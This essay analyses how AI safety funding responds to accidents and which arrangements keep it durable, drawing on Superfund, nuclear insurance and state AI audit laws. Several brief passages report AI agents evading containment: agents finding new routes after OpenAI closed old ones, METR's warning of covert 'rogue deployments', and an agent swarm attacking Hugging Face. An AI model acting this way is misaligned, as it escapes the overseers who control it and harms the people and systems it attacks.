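Suppose each additional accident leads others to spend another $200m on safety, and every $100m of safety work prevents two accidents a year. Then g·m is 4, and if donors give $100m, others cut back by $80m, so total spending rises by $20m. If the same $100m prevents one accident every five years, g·m is 0.4 and total spending rises by about $71m. Cuts by others therefore offset nearly all of a donation only if accidents raise spending a lot and safety spending prevents many accidents.

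Accidents don't always lead to useful safety work. OpenAI closed the routes its agents had used in early July, but this didn't stop them from finding another. The response to Covid-19 did little to prepare for the next pandemic. If others respond weakly to an accident or fix only the problem that caused it, donors lose less useful safety work by preventing it.

Some safety work also makes danger more visible. Better monitoring reveals incidents a company would otherwise miss, and evaluators can publish warnings before anyone is hurt. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering March to June, warned that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment" in which they run without people knowing.

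Safety effort does not have to fall when accidents become rarer. The nuclear industry kept paying for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), although the history of pandemic funding gives more support to the argument that effort falls. How far companies and governments cut back probably depends on whether the first response created laws, staff and regular funding, or only provided temporary emergency money.

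Donors' safety budgets are also larger, relative to companies', than the argument assumes. Donors expect to give more than four times as much in 2026 as the estimated yearly cost of safety staff at four leading developers, though that estimate excludes computing. A frightened government could outspend both donors and companies.

The writer concludes that donors should favour work that companies wouldn't do anyway, such as lobbying for new laws, finding ways to verify treaties and pursuing more ambitious research on controlling AI. That advice is reasonable even if the balance is weak. Choosing not to prevent accidents because they might alert people to the danger is much harder to justify, since accidents can hurt people who never agreed to the risk.

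The writer acknowledges that the argument fails once an accident could be unrecoverable. Suppose the chance of a later catastrophe is 10%, and a contained accident would frighten governments into lowering it to 8%. If the accident has more than about a 2.2% chance of being unrecoverable, it raises the overall risk. Nobody can measure that chance in advance. Amodei warned in September that within 6–12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet.

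### Which disasters raise funding?

Disasters are more likely to raise funding when people agree on the cause. A presidential commission investigated Three Mile Island for seven months and identified poor training and management as problems the industry could fix. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether Covid-19 came from an animal or a laboratory, and the two explanations call for different precautions. Congress never created an independent commission on the pandemic like the one that investigated the attacks of 11 September.

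The people who want to pay for safety must also still have money after the disaster. American nuclear companies could pay for INPO because they were still selling electricity, whereas the collapse of FTX destroyed the Future Fund's source of money. Similarly, an accident that caused a crash in AI shares might persuade AI safety donors to give a larger part of their wealth while greatly reducing that wealth.

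Advocates who have prepared before a disaster can turn the attention it brings into laws or budgets. Birkland found that scientists and engineers had organised to promote earthquake safety, and that after earthquakes Congress discussed ways to reduce the danger. No comparable group advocated for hurricane safety, and after hurricanes Congress talked mostly about relief. By July 2026, AI safety had such a group, including evaluators who had studied agents inside the leading companies.

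Another emergency can divert money from safety work even if it doesn't make people worry less about the original risk. The September 2001 attacks increased preparedness for terrorism while spending on other disasters fell. A war or financial crisis soon after an AI accident could likewise divert money from AI safety.

Finally, someone outside the responsible organisation must be able to insist on changes, or leaders may use the disaster to gain emergency powers instead. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had criticised the management of Pennsylvania's Peach Bottom nuclear plant for years, with little result. In 1987 the federal regulator learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and shut the plant down. INPO then pressed the owner's board for changes, and the company's top executives left. An AI company that misses the White House Accord's December deadline might be embarrassed,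 but the accord gives nobody the power to shut it down.

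## Arrangements that keep safety funded when incentives fall

Companies and governments often start funding safety when they are frightened, and the funding has to continue after the fear fades. Some arrangements last because ending them takes years or costs somebody a lot of money, while others lapse if nobody renews them.

### Who can stop the money?

An arrangement's durability depends on who can stop the money, how quickly they can do it and what it would cost them. Suppose a government would save S a year by ending a programme. It expects to hold office for another T years, would need d years to end the programme, and would pay a political or legal cost K for doing so. It gains from ending the programme if

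S·(T − d) > K

Suppose ending a safety programme would save a government $100m a year (S), the government considers only the next four years (T), and it regards the drawbacks of ending the programme as equivalent to losing $150m (K). If it can end the programme immediately, it saves $400m, which is more than $150m, so it stops paying. If ending the programme takes three years, it saves only $100m within the four years, so it keeps paying.

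Funding also depends on what happens if nobody acts. An American annual budget expires unless the House, the Senate and the president agree to renew it, whereas a permanent law normally continues unless all three agree to repeal it. If each independently has a 70% chance of supporting a programme in a given year, all three will support it 34% of the time and all three will oppose it 3% of the time. Real budgets do better than 34% because Congress votes on hundreds of programmes together, but a permanent law still has a large advantage.

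| Arrangement | Who can stop the money | How quickly | Cost to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | Lawmakers, by not renewing it | Within a year | Usually small |
| Earmarked levy | Lawmakers, by repealing it or letting it expire | Often years | A hole in the budget |
| Endowment | Trustees, within the terms of the gift | Months to years | Mostly reputation |
| Compulsory insurance | Lawmakers | Often years | Opposition from payers, if they gain something in return |
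| Legal duty to pay for audits | Lawmakers, or officials who stop enforcing it | Immediately, if enforcement stops | Small until something goes wrong |

### The tax that lapsed

Superfund, an American programme that cleans up hazardous waste, offers a natural experiment. Polluters must pay for the cleanup if the government can find them and they have the money. For other sites, Congress created a trust fund in 1980, financed mainly by taxes on oil and chemicals and later also by one on corporate income. All these taxes expired at the end of 1995.

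The Superfund trust fund took years to run down. Its balance fell from $4.7bn at the start of fiscal 1997 to $173m ten years later, according to *Superfund* (2008), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office. The Congressional Research Service's *Superfund Taxes or General Revenues* (2008) reports that the money not yet committed to projects had run out by the end of fiscal 2003.

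Clean-ups also slowed only after a delay. The table counts sites where workers finished all the physical construction. The averages come from *Superfund Underfunded*, a report by the campaign group Environment America, and from the Center for Public Integrity's *Broken Government*. The last two figures come from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which runs the programme.

| Fiscal years | Superfund taxes | Sites finished per year |
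|---|---|---|
| 1991–2000 | In force until the end of 1995 | 71 |
| 1995–2000 | Mostly lapsed | 79 |
| 2001–2006 | Lapsed | 42 |
| 2011–2020 | Lapsed | 12 |
| 2023 | Restored | 4 |
| 2025 | Restored | 1 |

The pace was therefore at least as fast just after the taxes lapsed as before. But a typical site finished in 1999 had taken about 12 years, so much of the work on it was done while the taxes were in force.

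The later slowdown had several causes. GAO's *Superfund* (2015) found that the EPA finished 80 of 630 available sites in fiscal 1999 but only 13 of 428 in fiscal 2013. At the 1999 rate, it would have finished about 54 in 2013, so the smaller number of sites explains only part of the drop. EPA officials said that the remaining sites were harder to clean up and that shortages of money and staff also contributed. Annual funding had fallen from about $2bn to $1.1bn in 2013 dollars, and GAO had earlier found that limited funding delayed work at some sites.

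Even while the old taxes provided the fund with income, the EPA could spend only what Congress approved each year. When the reserves ran out, clean-ups had to compete with other programmes for general revenue.

### What happened when it came back

Congress restored the chemical tax in 2021 and the oil tax in 2022. The Congressional Research Service's *The Hazardous Substance Superfund Trust Fund* (2025) explains that the chemical tax expires again at the end of 2031, while the oil tax is permanent and rises with inflation. Congress also let the EPA spend the receipts without the yearly vote it previously needed.

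The new money helped start clean-up work. Environment America counted 34 projects waiting for money in fiscal 2020, and EPA's *Superfund Remedial Annual Accomplishments Metrics* reports no unfunded sites in fiscal 2023. This improvement was largely due to the 2021 law's one-off $3.5bn. The new money hasn't yet helped the EPA finish more whole sites. EPA's *Superfund Remedial Annual Accomplishments Metrics Fiscal Year 2025* lists 72 completed construction projects but only one finished site. The US Chamber of Commerce, which wants Congress to repeal the chemical tax, says the extra revenue has failed to speed up clean-ups. But the typical site finished in 2013 had taken about 16 years, so it is too early to judge the restored taxes by the number of finished sites.

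Tax receipts also fell short of the government's $2.5bn forecast for fiscal 2024. *Superfund* (Gómez, 2025) puts the amount available that year at $1.44bn. Congress had already cut the EPA's budget, expecting the taxes to cover much of the gap, according to *Superfund tax shortfall* (Bogardus and Borst, 2024).

By fiscal 2026, more than half of the money from the reinstated Superfund taxes was replacing ordinary funding. Congress gave the programme about $1.2bn a year before the taxes returned and $282.8m in 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Environmental Protection Agency FY2026 Appropriations*. The taxes added about $1.61bn, so the programme had roughly $0.7bn more than before, ignoring inflation.

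This replacement makes the levy less useful but harder to abolish, because Congress would have to find the money elsewhere. Republican senators introduced another bill to repeal the oil tax in February 2026, when their party controlled Congress and the presidency. Yet EPA's *Fiscal Year 2027 Justification of Appropriation Estimates for the Committee on Appropriations* (2026) shows that the Trump administration plans to pay for long-term clean-ups entirely from Superfund taxes. The chemical tax, which provided 38% of the tax money available in fiscal 2025, is less secure because opponents can end it by blocking its renewal in 2031.

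### Money set aside in advance

Superfund also has something like an endowment. The EPA can put polluters' settlement payments into accounts reserved for particular sites and spend the money without asking Congress. The accounts held $3.7bn at the end of fiscal 2025. They earned about $205m in interest that year, enough to cover most of the $250m that the EPA paid out.

A $250m endowment that spent 4% a year could also cover the $10m budget of CAISI, the American AI testing centre, without an annual vote. It would need a mix of investments, because an endowment made up of AI shares would shrink in a crash. Its founding documents would also have to prevent the trustees from choosing another cause. The MacArthur Foundation still had billions of dollars when it stopped funding nuclear security work.

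### Nuclear insurance and its price

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires owners of American nuclear plants to insure the public against accidents, and in return limits their liability. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes two layers of cover. Each site must carry $500m of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 reactors in the pool share the excess, up to about $166m per reactor including a surcharge. Together the layers provide about $16.3bn.

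The pool gives each company a reason to care about its competitors' safety. A company with 20 reactors could owe $3.3bn after an accident at somebody else's plant, so it has more reason to help pay for the industry's shared inspections. But the pool also spreads the cost of carelessness, because the failed reactor's owner pays no more per reactor into the second layer than any other owner, although it may also lose its plant.

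The insurance mainly pays victims. After Three Mile Island, insurers paid about $71m in claims and legal costs, according to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the NRC, the federal nuclear regulator. The NRC then required owners to insure against the cost of cleaning up their own sites, and the minimum is now $1.06bn. Under the second layer of Price-Anderson, owners pay only after an accident and can spread their payments over more than six years, which protects them from bankruptcy but may keep victims waiting.

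Congress has extended the Act five times, most recently to 2065, and reactors already covered keep their protection for as long as they operate. The companies that pay for the insurance want the law to continue because it also caps their liability. Oil and chemical companies get no such benefit from Superfund taxes and lobby for their repeal.

In exchange for this durability, the industry bears less of the loss from an accident. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan involved three reactors and caused more than $90bn of damage to the public. For a similar accident in the United States, the law would cap liability at $47.8bn, and Congress would decide whether to pay the rest. Critics call the cap a subsidy. But because of limited liability, many owners couldn't pay for such a disaster anyway, so the pool may give victims more than they would otherwise get. Covering the damage would be harder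 with an AI version, because the worst disasters could cost far more than any pool could collect.

### What the state AI laws protect

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect in January 2027, goes further by requiring large developers, from 2028, to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). California and New York don't require these audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

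Illinois's audit requirement should make it harder for a developer to drop audits when a rival gets ahead, because other large developers have to pay for them too. It also doesn't depend on donors or a voluntary promise such as the White House Accord. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the developer must publish a summary of each audit.

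However, requiring a developer to pay for an audit doesn't require it to spend a certain amount on safety. A developer may change its safety plan as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. It could therefore weaken the plan, follow the weaker version and still pass that part of the audit.

The penalties may also be too small. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives maximum fines of $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones. If a thorough audit cost $5m, a developer might prefer to pay the fine, unless prosecutors counted several violations or customers objected.

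A crash in AI shares wouldn't end the audit duty by itself, because the law applies to developers with more than $500m in revenue in the previous year. A developer with $2bn in revenue could lose 70% of it and still need an audit. If its revenue fell to $400m, it would be exempt the following year, even if its models were as dangerous as before.

A president can't repeal a state law, but a state attorney general can neglect to enforce it. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, and New York's law also bars private lawsuits. California lets employees covered by its whistleblower rules sue over retaliation themselves, so this protection depends less on who holds office.

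The duties to publish plans and report incidents cost little to meet, which should help them survive a change of state government. The Illinois audit requirement is more vulnerable before 2028, while no auditor yet depends on it for income. Lawmakers could repeal it before anyone has carried out the first audit.

### Could Washington override them?

President Trump has tried to limit state AI laws since December 2025, when he ordered the attorney general to set up a team to challenge them in court. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). By late November no federal law had overridden the state laws, but pressure can weaken them without one. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law before courts had ruled on challenges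 from xAI and the Justice Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

A proposal from June 2026 shows how a stronger duty can be less durable. Republican congressman Jay Obernolte and Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan drafted a bill that would require audits every six months, with fines of up to $1m per violation per day. It would also stop states from regulating how developers build AI. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the audits and the restrictions on states would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. Developers could escape the audits if Congress did nothing, much as the Superfund taxes lapsed in 1995. States would regain their powers but might have to rebuild their enforcement systems.

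Obernolte and Trahan's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would block new state duties on AI developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. In November Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws stand. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the midterm elections gave the Democrats a 56–44 Senate majority. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto them. A bill broadly overriding state laws would therefore need Democratic support, while one protecting stricter state laws would need some Republicans and probably the president. If neither becomes law, the state laws stay in force unless a court blocks them.

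Illinois's frontier AI law also lets companies comply by meeting "equivalent" federal standards, according to MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*. If officials accepted a weak federal standard as equivalent, the state's audit requirement could remain law but achieve much less.

### Which pressures can each arrangement resist?

Each arrangement protects against some of the pressures described in earlier sections and remains exposed to others:

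| Arrangement | Pressures it resists | Where it remains weak |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | Few, although it can grow quickly after a disaster | Slumps, competing emergencies and political hostility |
| Earmarked levy | Competing emergencies and hostile annual votes | A slump in the taxed industry, expiry or repeal |
| Endowment | Competing emergencies and a donor who loses interest | A market crash or trustees who change course |
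| Compulsory insurance | Owners' ability to escape the loss, up to the cap | Harm above the cap and insolvent payers |
| Legal duty to pay for audits | Rivalry between covered developers and the loss of a donor | Poor enforcement, federal override or a fall in revenue |

Combining these arrangements helps because they fail for different reasons. If a levy funded an independent inspector and the law also required companies to buy audits, a market crash might reduce the levy's revenue without closing the inspector's office. The same legislature could still abolish both the levy and the audit requirement.

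### When money is too hard to stop

Protected money can sit unused or pay for work that no longer helps. The EPA Office of Inspector General (2026) found $5.9m idle in one reserved Superfund account. The EPA had neither gained access to 11 contaminated homes nor moved the money elsewhere. The idle sum is only about 0.2% of the money in such accounts, many of which have to cover decades of work. But Bogardus and Borst report that Susan Bodine, a former head of the EPA's waste office, warned that Superfund was receiving money faster than it spent it.

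Lawmakers can protect the amount of safety funding while letting independent experts change how it is spent. AI testing methods become outdated quickly, so a law that guaranteed funding for one test could soon waste most of the money. A fixed review date is also useful if funding continues while lawmakers debate changes, whereas a fixed expiry date makes it easier for opponents to end even successful work.

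No law can bind a ruler who is strong enough to ignore the courts. In the condition at the start of this section, K is large only if judges, officials or voters can punish whoever stops the funding. Once a ruler no longer needs their cooperation, K falls to almost nothing and d may fall from years to days. An endowment held abroad would be harder to seize, but inside the country it could pay only for work the ruler allowed.
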